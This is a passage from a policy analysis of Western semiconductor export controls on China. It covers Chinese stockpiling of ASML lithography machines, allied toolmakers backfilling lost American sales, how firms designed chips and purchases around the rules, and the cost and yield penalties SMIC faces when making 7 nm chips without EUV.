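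Estimates of China's total stock of immersion machines come mainly from one CTS report, published in September 2026 and written by Nicholas Brown, a former American export control official, and Saif Khan, a former White House technology adviser. They count 343 ASML immersion machines that Chinese-owned fabs imported between 2012 and early 2026. About 270 are NXT:1980i machines, 28 are newer models and some 45 are older. The Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao's account of the report, *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备* (2026), adds that the count excludes foreign-owned fabs in China and does not subtract machines that owners have retired or re-exported. The number in working order may therefore be lower.

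CTS estimates that Chinese fabs imported about 90 NXT:1980i machines in 2024 and 89 in 2025, for more than $13 billion. More than half of the stock would then have arrived in a little over two years. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody can reconstruct these yearly numbers from ASML's accounts. Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, also arrive at about 90 for 2024 by multiplying ASML's 129 immersion sales by the House committee's figure of 70 per cent. If CTS used the same inputs, the match does little to confirm its estimate. The committee's percentage also seems to include foreign-owned fabs in China, in which case 90 is too high for Chinese companies alone.

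The number of machines is a poor guide to how many AI chips will be made. CTS estimates that one NXT:1980i, in a fab with enough of the other equipment, could support more than 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors a year. At that rate, 270 machines could support 27 million a year, but the American government estimated that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025. Most of the machines make other chips, such as 28 nm chips for cars and household electronics, and Huawei is also short of advanced memory.

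### Separating the rush from ordinary growth

A rough way to estimate stockpiling is to compare sales with the long-run trend. China's equipment imports grew by an average of about 19 per cent a year between 2016 and 2025. The five toolmakers sold China about $23 billion of goods and services in 2022. At 19 per cent annual growth, sales would have reached $32 billion in 2024, but they were $5 billion to $6 billion higher. This gap probably understates stockpiling, because the 19 per cent average includes the stockpiling years. It could also overstate it, because the heavily subsidised industry may have been expanding faster for other reasons.

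A second way to gauge stockpiling is to look for a later slump, because purchases brought forward should be missing afterwards. ASML expected China to account for around 20 per cent of its sales in 2026, TrendForce reports, and forecast total sales of €34–39 billion. That works out at €6.8–7.8 billion from China, a quarter to a third less than the €10.2 billion of 2024. Sales would fall but not collapse, so Chinese fabs were evidently going to buy a good deal more than in 2022 even without stockpiling.

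China's share of ASML's system sales may have fallen to 19 per cent partly because chipmakers elsewhere were buying more EUV machines. Lianhe Zaobao relays CTS's estimate that China took 60 to 70 per cent of ASML's immersion machines over the whole period from early 2024 to early 2026, and this explanation holds if China was still taking that share in early 2026. Demand outside China also affected the earlier rise. ASML describes its mainstream business outside China as weak in 2025, which pushed up China's share without any extra Chinese purchases.

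Delivery dates are also misleading evidence of stockpiling. ASML has said its 2024 shipments to China were high partly because it was filling orders delayed by supply shortages. The buyer of a machine that arrived in 2024 may have ordered it a year or two earlier, either out of fear of restrictions or because it needed the machine.

Equipment makers have given different accounts of Chinese stockpiling. A Lam Research executive spoke in August 2024 of "inventory stocking" by Chinese customers over several years. In October 2025 ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, dismissed worries about stockpiling, according to Parameter's *ASML Stock Surges on Earnings Beat While China Concerns Emerge*. Dassen had an incentive to do so, because investors dislike sales pulled forward from later years and the House committee had just criticised ASML's Chinese business. TrendForce (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs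 projection that Chinese spending on fab equipment will rise from $44.3 billion in 2026 to $60.7 billion in 2028. That growth would be odd if fabs had already bought everything they needed, though Chinese toolmakers may take much of the increase.

CSIS calls early purchasing the most likely explanation for the toolmakers' rapid growth in China. The evidence is good for the timing of purchases and the switch between ASML models. The data support a rush totaling billions of dollars a year, but not a more exact figure.

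### Three years of machines at CXMT and YMTC

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that CXMT and YMTC had accumulated enough ASML machines to cover about three years of expansion. News sites in several languages repeated the claim, but Clubic's *RAM : CXMT et YMTC ont accumulé en masse des machines DUV d'ASML* attributes the figure to a single Financial Times source. The claim concerns machines for new production lines, not the parts needed to run existing ones.

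A stock of that size is believable, given CTS's estimate of 179 imports in two years and the expansion that Chinese memory makers plan. CXMT has three fabs that can each process around 100,000 wafers a month, and its plans could take it past 600,000 in total. If each memory wafer passed through an immersion machine 20 times (an invented figure), an extra 300,000 wafers a month would mean 6 million passes. Fedasiuk and Torres calculate that one of ASML's current immersion machines could make at most 2.4 million passes a year, or 200,000 a month. CXMT would therefore need 30 machines if they never stopped, and 60 if they ran at half that speed. YMTC would also need machines, since it expects to more than double its capacity by 2027, according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China.

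If the claim is right, a ban on new immersion machines at the end of 2026 would not slow the two companies' expansion until the second half of 2029. A company that builds faster than planned would use up its stockpile sooner, and CXMT has the profits to build faster. The stockpiles may also cover only lithography. In that case, a ban on etching and deposition machines could stop a new production line, unless the company had stockpiled those too or could buy Chinese ones.

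The stockpiled equipment could matter beyond memory chips. CTS warns that firms can move whole machines or key components to restricted fabs, or send half-finished wafers from one fab to another. If a ban comes late, AI chipmakers might therefore be able to draw on equipment held in other firms' fabs.

### The delay before December 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security updated its October 2022 rules in October 2023 and did not issue the next large package until 2 December 2024. Schneider gave that package "a C+" and called its late release "deeply harmful". Allen thought the new rules were stronger than the 2023 rules but said that stockpiling had reduced their effect. He estimated that Chinese buyers had already bought three to five years' worth of equipment, and that China's 49 per cent share of some toolmakers' sales in one quarter reflected purchases meant for 2025 to 2027.

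Patel blamed the content of the rules as much as their timing. He said Chinese buying had surged after October 2022, once customers realised how much they could still get. He also doubted that buying would fall as soon as Allen expected, because earlier waves had lasted longer than the market could explain. He was right about 2025. ASML predicted that July that China would provide around 25 per cent of its sales for the year, but China provided 33 per cent of its system sales. Buying fell in 2026, within the "year or two" that Allen had allowed.

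John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House Select Committee on the CCP, had written to the toolmakers that China was stockpiling equipment to become self-sufficient. Committee staff later found that Lam Research's sales to Chinese companies on U.S. restricted lists as of February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion in its 2023 financial year to $3.7 billion in 2024. Over the same period, its sales to companies already listed at the time of sale fell by about $900 million. The committee suspects that newer firms, many of which Washington listed only in December 2024, were buying in place of those already listed. If so, the delay in listing them let Chinese companies buy around $2 billion more equipment from Lam alone. The committee does not accuse Lam of breaking any law.

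Chinese fabs' main window to stockpile ASML's machines ran until September 2024, when the Dutch rules widened. The American rules of December 2024 mattered less because they exempted shipments from the Netherlands. Fedasiuk and Torres describe the window as a two-year opportunity. But Chinese fabs seem to have imported almost as many NXT:1980i machines in 2025, when exports needed a Dutch licence, as in 2024. An earlier rule would have kept out few machines if officials had still approved the sales.

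### Servicing and secrecy

Stockpiling machines gives only limited protection, because the toolmakers' engineers usually help to install them and keep them running. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that specialists make maintenance visits about every six months. In *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), IO+ predicts that the share of usable chips will decline within 12 to 18 months if ASML stops servicing, but gives no evidence for that range. A ban that covered servicing could therefore affect machines that Chinese fabs already own, and would affect the uninstalled ones first. It is uncertain how well local engineers could take over.

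Stockpiling also works against Beijing's own plans. CSIS suggests that the rush for foreign machines temporarily slowed the growth of demand for Chinese ones. When CXMT buys an ASML machine for 2028, the order goes to a Dutch company instead of a Chinese lithography company.

Allen and Schneider disagree about whether governments could have moved faster. Washington, acting alone, put its equipment rules into force the day it announced them in October 2022. After the January 2023 understanding, Japan needed about six months to bring its rules into force and the Netherlands a little over seven. Allen argues that so many governments, agencies and companies cannot agree on 200 pages of rules quickly. They could hardly do it in secret either. Schneider replied that Washington had the legal power to bind Dutch and Japanese firms without waiting. The MATCH Act would use that power as a threat, but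 it would first give allies several months to comply, and buyers could keep ordering during that time.

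## Allied sales where American suppliers have withdrawn

A stockpile of machines eventually runs out, but a ban that binds only one country's firms lets Chinese fabs keep ordering from suppliers elsewhere. Backfilling is when a supplier in one country takes over sales that another country forbids its own firms to make. The worked example assumed that allied firms would take over half of the sales American firms lost, but nobody has measured the true share. Allied firms' sales to China grew greatly after 2022, though it is hard to tell how many of those orders American firms would otherwise have won.

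### When an allied machine can replace an American one

When only some suppliers leave the Chinese market, it becomes more valuable to the firms that stay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Japanese firm could develop a rival to an American machine for $500 million. Chinese fabs spend $400 million a year on machines of this type, and the Japanese firm would keep 45 cents of every dollar after production costs. With the American firm still selling, the Japanese firm might win 5 per cent of the market and earn $9 million a year, so it would take more than fifty years to recover its development costs. If the American firm has to leave and the Japanese firm wins half the market, it earns $90 million a year and recovers those costs in under six years. It can then use the profits to challenge the American firm in other markets.

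The investment looks much worse if the Japanese firm expects its own government to join the ban, because two years of sales would bring in only $180 million. A firm that already has a suitable machine does not face this risk, since each extra sale makes money even if the market closes next year. Allied firms will therefore probably fill the gap first with existing machines, and new rivals will probably appear only where those firms expect the gap to last.

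Allied suppliers offer ready substitutes for some American machines but almost none for others. SemiAnalysis judged that if Washington restricted dry etching tools, Tokyo Electron would quickly replace Lam Research, the market leader. CSIS quotes Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, as saying soon after the October 2022 rules that Chinese customers could find alternatives to American deposition tools in Japan and to American measuring tools in the Netherlands and Japan. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* puts the share of Applied Materials and Lam at 91 per cent for plasma chemical vapour deposition tools, which grow thin films from gases, and at 100 per cent for electrochemical coating tools. A Chinese fab that loses access to these tools has to find a Chinese supplier or operate without them.

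American law also restricts some substitutes, because an allied machine with enough American parts needs an American licence. SemiAnalysis therefore limited its warning to foreign firms that neither design nor build their tools in the United States.

A fab choosing between two similar etching machines also has good reason to prefer the one whose maker will still send an engineer to service it, and ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that Tokyo Electron still can. Industry sources told CSIS that Chinese customers were also requiring toolmakers to remove American citizens from their supply chains and to ship from outside the United States. American firms can therefore lose orders even for machines they may still legally sell.

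Project 909 suggests that even slow licensing can open a gap for allied suppliers, because Washington had not refused the American sales when allied firms stepped in. But this account relies on Reinsch's recollection and gives no figures, so it does not show how much business American firms lost.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2022), which represents American chip companies, explained that allied firms could usually move faster because their governments required licences almost only for goods on the multilateral lists, and generally approved applications unless they saw a risk of military use. The association gave this description nine months before the October 2022 rules, so the US government had good warning of what allied firms would be free to sell.

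### What the trade statistics show

The most thorough measurement is in *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It uses monthly export data from January 2017 to August 2024 for the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia, though the series for South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore end a few months earlier. The data cover 32 customs categories, of which 17 are for equipment, 13 for chips and two for wafers and related chemicals.

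The economists then selected four rounds of American rules that applied to all Chinese buyers. These took effect in June 2020, August 2022, October 2022 and November 2023. Only the last two covered equipment, and each covered five categories of it. The economists left out the Entity List, which affects only named companies.

Comparing exports before and after the rules would mislead, because Chinese demand was rising anyway. Bonnet and colleagues instead compared exports of each targeted product to China with two other flows: the same product going to other countries, and untargeted chip-related products going to China. In simplified form, the equation is

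exports = exp(β × After × China × Targeted + averages)

"After" equals 1 once the rules are in force, "China" equals 1 for shipments to China, and "Targeted" equals 1 for products that the rules cover, so the coefficient β applies only when all three equal 1. The averages account for each exporter's usual trade in a product with each destination, its worldwide sales of that product each month, and its monthly sales of all the products to each destination. For equipment from the six exporters other than the United States, β was 0.508. Their exports of covered equipment to China were therefore e^0.508 − 1, or 66 per cent, higher than expected from the comparison flows.

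| Exports to China | Estimated effect of the American rules |
|---|---|
| American chips | 22% lower (36% lower with a method that counts only months with some trade) |
| American equipment | No significant change |
| Chips from the six other exporters | No significant change on average |
| Equipment from the six other exporters | 66% higher |
| – European Union | 139% higher |
| – Singapore | 94% higher |
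| – Japan | 65% higher |
| – South Korea and Malaysia | No significant change |
| – Taiwan | 38% lower |

The 66 per cent rise in allied equipment exports is worth roughly $11.45 billion a year, measured against average exports before the rules. A 13 per cent export subsidy would have had the same effect, on the usual assumption that exports rise by 5 per cent for each 1 per cent fall in cost. The October 2022 rules account for a 28 per cent rise and the November 2023 rules for a 74 per cent rise. Before the rules, allied equipment exports did not follow a different trend from the exports they are compared with. The estimate rises slightly when the comparison includes every traded product instead of the 32 categories.

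The result in the second row is the hardest to reconcile with a simple account of backfilling. American equipment exports to China did not fall measurably, so the data show no American loss for allied firms to replace. Chinese fabs bought far more equipment, and most of the growth went to other exporters. American firms might have won some of that growth without the rules, and losing it to other exporters would still be backfilling, but the amount cannot be determined from the study.

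Customs data also record where a machine was shipped from, not who made it. Applied Materials and KLA have plants in Singapore, and Lam has its largest factory in Malaysia. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins*, the three American firms earned $19 billion in China in their 2025 financial years, while direct American shipments of tools to China came to about $2 billion. CSIS calculates that the three firms' equipment sales in China were 1.1 times American equipment exports there in 2016 and 3.1 times in 2024. Some of Singapore's 94 per cent increase may therefore come from American companies supplying the same customers from Singapore.

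Chinese demand is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. If Beijing's subsidies raised fabs' demand for the same machines that Washington had targeted, the estimate would include that increase as an effect of the American rules. Bonnet and colleagues could not control for monthly Chinese demand for each product, because that would have absorbed the effect they were trying to measure. When they controlled for demand in broader product groups, β fell to 0.313, which implies an increase of 37 per cent instead of 66.

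ASML's 2023 deliveries to China, like those of 2024, included delayed orders from earlier years, according to the annual report that TechPowerUp quotes. Those deliveries would count towards the European Union's 139 per cent even though the orders came before many of the controls. ASML's lithography machines also have no American rival, so growth in their sales cannot have replaced American sales.

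The timing suggests that stockpiling caused much of the rise in allied equipment exports, which became strong only about eight months after a rule took effect. For the October 2022 rules, that was June 2023, just before Japan's own controls began. Bonnet and colleagues list fear of Dutch and Japanese restrictions as one of three causes, alongside the limits on American sales and the reach of American law over foreign firms, but their method cannot separate the three. The data do not identify buyers or machine models, and they end before the American rules of December 2024.

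The six countries' exports of the same equipment to South-East Asia also rose, by a little over half as much as their exports to China. Some of those machines may have gone on to Chinese fabs, but Bonnet and colleagues did not trace them, and new fabs and toolmakers' factories in the region could also explain the rise.

### What the companies' accounts show

Company accounts record sales regardless of where a machine ships from. The American and Dutch figures below come from Tom's Hardware, and the figure for Tokyo Electron is the House committee's, as reported by Caixin Global (2025).

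| Company | China's share of sales, 2024 | China's share of sales, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials (United States) | 37% | 30% ($8.53 billion) |
| Lam Research (United States) | 42% | 34% ($6.21 billion) |
| KLA (United States) | 43% | 33% ($4.01 billion) |
| ASML (Netherlands), machines only | 41% | 33% |
| Tokyo Electron (Japan) | 44% | – |

China's share of the American firms' sales fell by 7 to 10 percentage points in 2025, and its share of ASML's fell by 8. The similar declines suggest that the American firms were not losing Chinese sales to ASML, but they are weak evidence about losses to allied suppliers in general. A 2025 figure for Tokyo Electron would be more useful because it competes with all three American firms. These shares also depend on how fast each company's sales grew outside China.

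The House Select Committee on the CCP made a more direct comparison, using sales to Chinese companies that were already on American restricted lists at the time. Between 2022 and 2024 the three American firms' sales to these companies fell by 56 per cent, to $786 million, while ASML's and Tokyo Electron's more than tripled, to $2.98 billion and $1.23 billion.

These figures imply that the American firms lost about $1 billion a year in sales and that the two allied firms gained at least $2.8 billion. Even if all the lost American sales went to ASML or Tokyo Electron, they would explain little more than a third of the allied gain. Allied sales also tripled partly because the lists grew. Washington listed the memory maker YMTC in December 2022, so the figures include machines sold to it in summer 2023 but not those sold in summer 2022. The longer list should have raised the American figures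 too, which makes their decline more striking.

The committee also counted 2024 sales to every company on the lists as of February 2025, including companies that Washington listed only after the sale. By that count, two of the American firms earned 20 per cent of their worldwide revenue from restricted companies, and ASML and Tokyo Electron earned 19 per cent. American firms were therefore at a disadvantage with customers already listed, but they sold as heavily as their allied competitors to companies that Washington had not yet listed.

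Applied's finance chief, Brice Hill, told analysts that the accumulated American restrictions were equivalent to about 10 per cent of the Chinese market in the 2024 financial year and more than double that in 2025. If Hill meant roughly the same market that SEMI values at $49.3 billion, Applied was shut out of more than $10 billion of annual purchases that its allied and Chinese competitors could still bid for.

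### The argument over a level playing field

By early 2023, SemiAnalysis reports, the American toolmakers Applied, Lam and KLA were already warning that the restrictions would let Tokyo Electron and the Dutch firm ASM International gain market share, which would weaken the controls. In Export Compliance Daily's *American Toolmakers Viewed as 'Biggest Losers' in US-China Chip War* (2024), the analyst Paul Triolo described their longer-term fear that lower profits would leave less for research, and that in ten years they could be out of China and facing Chinese competitors everywhere else. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* supports them, arguing that uniquely broad and unilateral American rules encourage Chinese fabs to design their production lines without American suppliers.

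Washington can meet a demand for equal treatment by loosening its own rules or by tightening everyone else's, and lawmakers have taken up the second option. Senator Pete Ricketts (2026), in a summary of the MATCH Act, complains of "allied companies backfilling U.S. tools", and the House committee wants toolmakers in all the supplier countries to bear the short-term pain equally. The chipmaker Micron has been a driving force behind the bill, according to Idaho Business Review's *Micron urges Congress to tighten chip tool export rules targeting China* (2026). Micron competes with CXMT and YMTC and buys tools rather than selling them, so a uniform ban would hurt its rivals without costing it any tool sales.

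The usual reply is that the toolmakers have done very well. Fortune (2025) observed that their warnings "rang hollow" while the AI boom lifted revenue to new records, although by early 2025 Applied blamed the risk of new controls for a lukewarm forecast. Lam's accounts offer evidence for both sides. It told investors in October 2026 that licence rules had already cut its Chinese revenue, yet that revenue was $2.89 billion in the latest quarter, up from $2.28 billion a year earlier. China's share of Lam's sales fell from 43 to 35 per cent over the same period. The Next Web reports that Applied expects to lose $600 million to $710 million of Chinese revenue in its 2026 financial year, or between 2 and 3 per cent of its total sales in 2025.

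Gregory Allen made the fullest case against the industry in November 2024, in ten judgements for CSIS. Seven concern China and the history of the policy:

- China planned to replace foreign equipment long before the controls. A 2015 roadmap called for Chinese-made tools to supply half of the equipment for 90–32 nm production before 2020.
- Controls and Chinese progress have no simple relationship. China came to dominate solar cells, where Washington imposed no controls.
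- Controls have sometimes helped Chinese firms and sometimes hindered them.
- The 2022 rules strengthened a policy that began in 2019.
- Chinese toolmakers grew quickly both before and after the controls, from a very small base.
- Their research spending grew explosively too, though somewhat more slowly after 2021.
- No change in American or allied policy would persuade Beijing to stop.

Allen also judges that the leading American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers kept growing strongly in China as the controls tightened. The three American firms grew faster there than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024. Allen thinks the controls changed which machines China bought and where the advanced ones went, but probably not total world demand. The controls also led American firms to ship from plants abroad, in Allen's view.

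Allen's evidence counts against the claim that American firms have suffered badly so far. It is weaker against the claim about backfilling, because a firm can sell more every year and still lose share in a market that is growing faster. Allen also attributes much of the growth to stockpiling. Even if China would have replaced foreign tools anyway, American firms might have sold there profitably for several more years without the controls. Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, reports that Chinese-made tools reached about 35 per cent of those installed in Chinese fabs in 2025, so some of the business that American firms lost went to Chinese companies rather than allied ones.

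Toolmakers' executives have undercut the argument about research budgets. The House committee quotes KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, saying that it "doesn't matter that much" whether customers invest in China, since they would build elsewhere. Wennink similarly expected only a "temporary hiccup" for ASML if China were excluded from growth. Their view is most plausible for advanced chips, which the world will want wherever they are made. It is less plausible for older chips, because many companies outside China fear a glut and are reluctant to build fabs for them.

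### Allied firms' stake in staying out

Backfilling should make a coalition harder to form the longer one country acts alone. A government that joins two years late has to ask its firms to give up both the sales they had at the start and those they have gained since, and the firms will have hired staff and expanded factories to meet the extra demand. ASML's dependence on sales to China did rise steeply between 2022 and 2024.

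The Netherlands and Japan introduced export controls in 2023, while their firms' sales to China were climbing. The Dutch government widened its rules in September 2024, when China's share of ASML's sales was near its peak. Growing sales to China evidently did not stop either government from joining, although both might have joined sooner or gone further if those sales had not been growing.

The theory better explains what the allies left out of their controls. The Dutch and Japanese countrywide controls cover a limited set of advanced machines, including immersion models that have no American substitute. The House committee found that, as of October 2025, no ally had matched the American restrictions on selling other tools and services to listed Chinese companies. American firms have had to give up the most business in those sales, so allied firms have the most to gain from them.

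A rival explanation is that allied governments lacked the legal power to restrict most sales to particular buyers. They already lacked it before October 2022, so the extra sales cannot have caused that lack of power, though they may have made ministers less eager to seek it. Suppliers also do not always take the opportunity to sell more. Taiwan's equipment exports to China fell, which Bonnet and colleagues attribute to its close ties with the American chip industry.

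ASML's Chinese business has since shrunk, so the Dutch should now be easier to persuade if their resistance depends on how much business they stand to lose. ASML still objects, however. In October its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing machines, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), which appeared in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times and cites Reuters.

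## How Chinese firms adapt between rounds of restrictions

Chinese firms can respond to a ban by building the missing machine, as Dassen's warning assumes, but they also have quicker options. Buyers look for goods that fall just outside the wording of a rule, and chipmakers push older machines to make chips that the rules aimed to prevent. Replacing the foreign machines takes longest but is the hardest response to counter with later rules.

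### Buying what the rules left out

The October 2022 rules restricted an AI chip only if it exceeded limits on both computing speed and the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia kept the computing speed of its A100 chip, cut the data rate from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, and by November was selling the modified chip in China as the A800. It later made the H800 from the faster H100 in the same way.

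A slower connection between chips matters most when thousands of them train one large model, because they keep exchanging results. In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Allen (2025) cites Liang Wenfeng, chief executive of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Liang complained that American restrictions forced Chinese firms to use two to four times the computing power for the same result. Allen attributes the extra computing power to the H800. Part of it probably had other causes, since the H800 calculates as fast as the H100, and DeepSeek still trained its V3 model on H800s.

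In October 2023 the Bureau replaced the connection limit with limits on computing speed and on computing speed per unit of chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates far more slowly than the H100 but has more memory and reads it faster, so it is better at running a finished model than at training one. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required licences for the H20 too, and that summer it agreed to grant them. Both the earlier rules and the October 2023 rules set exact limits, so Nvidia could reduce what each rule measured and keep as much of the chip's other performance as possible.

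The limits on lithography machines had the same weakness, and at first a plain error as well. Fuller (2023), in *Tech War or Phony War?*, explains that the American standard of 2022 covered machines with a resolution of 45 nm or better, and told exporters to calculate the resolution as

resolution = k × wavelength ÷ lens aperture

with k set at 0.35. For an immersion machine this gives 0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35 = 50 nm, which is outside the limit, although such machines can print lines 38 nm wide. The Dutch rule of 2023 measured overlay instead, meaning how accurately a machine lines up one layer with the next. It covered immersion machines with an error of 1.5 nm or less, and the NXT:1980i fell just outside. The American revision of October 2023 raised the limit to 2.4 nm to include that model.

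| Restriction | What it left out | How buyers and sellers used the gap | When a later rule closed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| American chip limits, October 2022 | Fast chips with slow connections | Nvidia sold the A800 and H800 | October 2023 |
| American chip limits, October 2023 | Slower chips with fast memory | Nvidia sold the H20 | April 2025, partly reversed that summer |
| Dutch immersion limit, September 2023 | Machines with an overlay error above 1.5 nm | Chinese fabs ordered the NXT:1980i | September 2024, with licences still possible |

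These gaps lasted between twelve and eighteen months. Gaps that long weaken controls on machines more than controls on chips, because an AI chip is out of date within a few years while a lithography machine can work for decades.

Firms also avoid controls by ordering through other companies, or ostensibly for fabs that face fewer restrictions. The US government put SMIC on the Entity List in 2020 and barred its advanced Shanghai fab from buying equipment for 10 nm and below. According to Fuller, SMIC then ordered equipment for its older fabs that only the Shanghai fab could plausibly use. Outside vendors, some of them probably SMIC subsidiaries, ordered the spare parts, and one was next to SMIC's Beijing fab. In 2023 the Shanghai fab made the 7 nm processor for Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone.

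Much of this account rests on an interview with someone close to the American toolmakers, who also told Fuller that the Bureau was approving licences widely, with little regard for its own technical standards. If so, SMIC had little need for clever disguise. Fuller thinks the Bureau was much stricter with YMTC because YMTC was on the Entity List, but SMIC was on it too, so the listing can't be the whole explanation.

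The October 2023 revision also replaced "capable of" with "designed for" in its description of restricted equipment, to match the Japanese wording. Exporters could therefore more easily get a licence for a machine designed for 28 nm but able to do more advanced work.

Buyers could also get around the controls by purchasing through companies that were not on the Entity List, which the House Select Committee on the CCP suspected was happening, based on Lam Research's sales. In September 2025 the Bureau extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but that November it suspended the rule for a year under a trade truce with Beijing. Even when in force, an ownership rule misses new firms that belong to a city government, as several Chinese chip companies do.

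Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute propose to prevent these workarounds by regulating machines based on what they can do, with a presumption of denial for all of China. Because the rule would cover the whole country, it would no longer matter which affiliate bought a machine or which node it declared. The technical thresholds would recreate the problem of Nvidia's A800 chip, since a toolmaker could sell a machine just below them. A ban on every immersion machine would leave no threshold to design around, but it would also stop sales to fabs that make only car chips.

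### Making advanced chips on older machines

The finest lines an immersion machine can print directly are 38 nm wide with 38 nm gaps, so the pattern repeats every 76 nm. SMIC's most advanced process, called N+3, has metal wires that repeat every 32.5 nm and transistor fins that repeat about every 32 nm. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took apart a Huawei phone processor made on N+3 and worked out how SMIC probably makes the fins:

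1. A lithography machine prints temporary lines that repeat every 128 nm.
2. A deposition machine coats the lines with a thin film. Etching removes the film everywhere except on the sides of each line, and then removes the line itself. Two thin walls remain for every line, so the pattern repeats every 64 nm.
3. The fab repeats the second step, using the walls as the new lines. The pattern now repeats every 32 nm.

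The fab then has to remove the unwanted parts of the pattern, which takes more exposures. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China develops domestic DUV lithography, but likelihood of EUV advance remains wafer-thin*, each pattern that an EUV machine prints in one exposure takes two to four or more cycles of deposition, etching and cleaning without EUV. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (2026) cites a comparison in which the most demanding part of a 7 nm process, up to the second layer of wiring, takes about 19 masks (the patterned plates) without EUV and about 10 with it.

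The total penalty is lower than these figures suggest because other layers are coarse enough for a single exposure. Fedasiuk and Torres calculate that a 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and about a dozen of them need repeated exposure. They estimate that Chinese fabs use one and a half to two times as much machine time per wafer as TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, does with EUV.

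Extra steps also create defects. The usual way to see their effect is a simple formula:

yield = e^(−D × A)

where yield is the share of chips that work, D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. SemiAnalysis has estimated D at about 0.14 for SMIC's 7 nm process, roughly double the figure for TSMC's comparable and more advanced processes, as Tom's Hardware reports.

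| Chip | Area | Yield with 0.14 defects per cm² (SMIC) | Yield with 0.07 (TSMC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor, such as Huawei's Kirin 9030 | 1.4 cm² | 82% | 91% |
| Large AI processor (assumed size) | 6.5 cm² | 40% | 63% |

The formula is crude, but it helps to interpret the yields that industry insiders gave the Hindustan Times: about 40 per cent for advanced chips made on DUV machines, against the usual 80 per cent. The 40 per cent fits a large AI chip. The 80 per cent would require fewer defects than TSMC is estimated to have, so it probably describes smaller chips, and the real comparison for AI processors may be closer to 40 per cent against 63 per cent. With the extra machine time included, SMIC needs roughly 2.4 to 3.2 times as much lithography time as TSMC for each working AI processor.

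SMIC can make up for a penalty of that size by buying more machines, which is one reason the stockpile matters. Fedasiuk and Torres expect China's machines to be able to make the 1.6 million processor dies that Huawei wants in 2026. A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, and some AI processors contain two. They point out that most of the 800,000 AI processors Huawei reportedly shipped in 2025 used dies that TSMC had made before sanctions took effect. Huawei's 2025 sales are therefore weak evidence of what SMIC can make.

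The American Enterprise Institute report puts the cost of SMIC's planned 5 nm process at 40 to 50 per cent above TSMC's, with yields as low as 20 per cent. SMIC's N+3 is a different process. Ahmad and Wagner classify it as a third version of 7 nm that matches the density of TSMC's N6, and TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* finds it significantly less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. N+3's wires are closer together than those in Intel's newest chips, but Ahmad and Wagner call that a cherry-picked measure.

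Staying at 7 nm limits the performance of the finished chip. The Kirin 9030 Pro runs about as fast as the best Android phones of three years earlier. Its fastest core uses 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores uses 1 watt and is 20 per cent faster on integer calculations. Part of that gap comes from Huawei's designs and part from the manufacturing process. David Dai of the broker Bernstein told the Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have.

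SMIC still makes money. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its factories ran at 93.7 per cent of capacity, its gross margin rose to 25.3 per cent, and it told customers to expect higher prices. The controls gave SMIC customers with no other supplier, because Chinese AI firms cannot use TSMC's best processes and no other Chinese manufacturer mass-produces 7 nm logic chips. But SMIC's co-chief executive attributed the latest surge mostly to simpler chips that surround AI processors, so the profits do not prove that 7 nm production is profitable.

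CXMT's memory is a second test of what immersion machines can do. Its rivals use EUV for some layers, and ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in July 2026 that chipmakers were increasingly replacing repeated exposures with cheaper single EUV exposures. CXMT has to keep using immersion. Ahmad and Wagner found CXMT memory in some versions of the same Huawei phone and Samsung memory in others. CXMT's chip stored about 0.3 gigabits per square millimetre, equivalent to the generation its competitors call 1z. Samsung's chip came from the next generation, 1a, which has shipped in volume since 2022.

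Chinese firms have had less trouble increasing volume. Tom's Hardware expects CXMT to process about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, up from 40,000 in 2020 and only 25,000 fewer than Micron. In September 2026 CXMT announced mass production of its fifth-generation process, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. High memory prices make it easier to sell chips that cost more to produce. In 2023, Fuller thought that strict enforcement of the new lithography rules could push SMIC back to 14 nm and stop CXMT at about 18 nm. Neither happened, but enforcement was never as strict as in his scenario.

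### Chinese tools in Chinese fabs

Bernstein estimates that Chinese toolmakers' share of equipment sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Wang's figure for 2025 is higher, at 35 per cent, up from about 25 per cent in 2024, because it is a share of tools installed in fabs rather than of sales. Using the same data, 이 (2026), in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, puts the Chinese share of Chinese firms' spending on new equipment at about 23 per cent. Chinese toolmakers sell few of the most expensive machines, so their share is larger by number of machines than by money spent.

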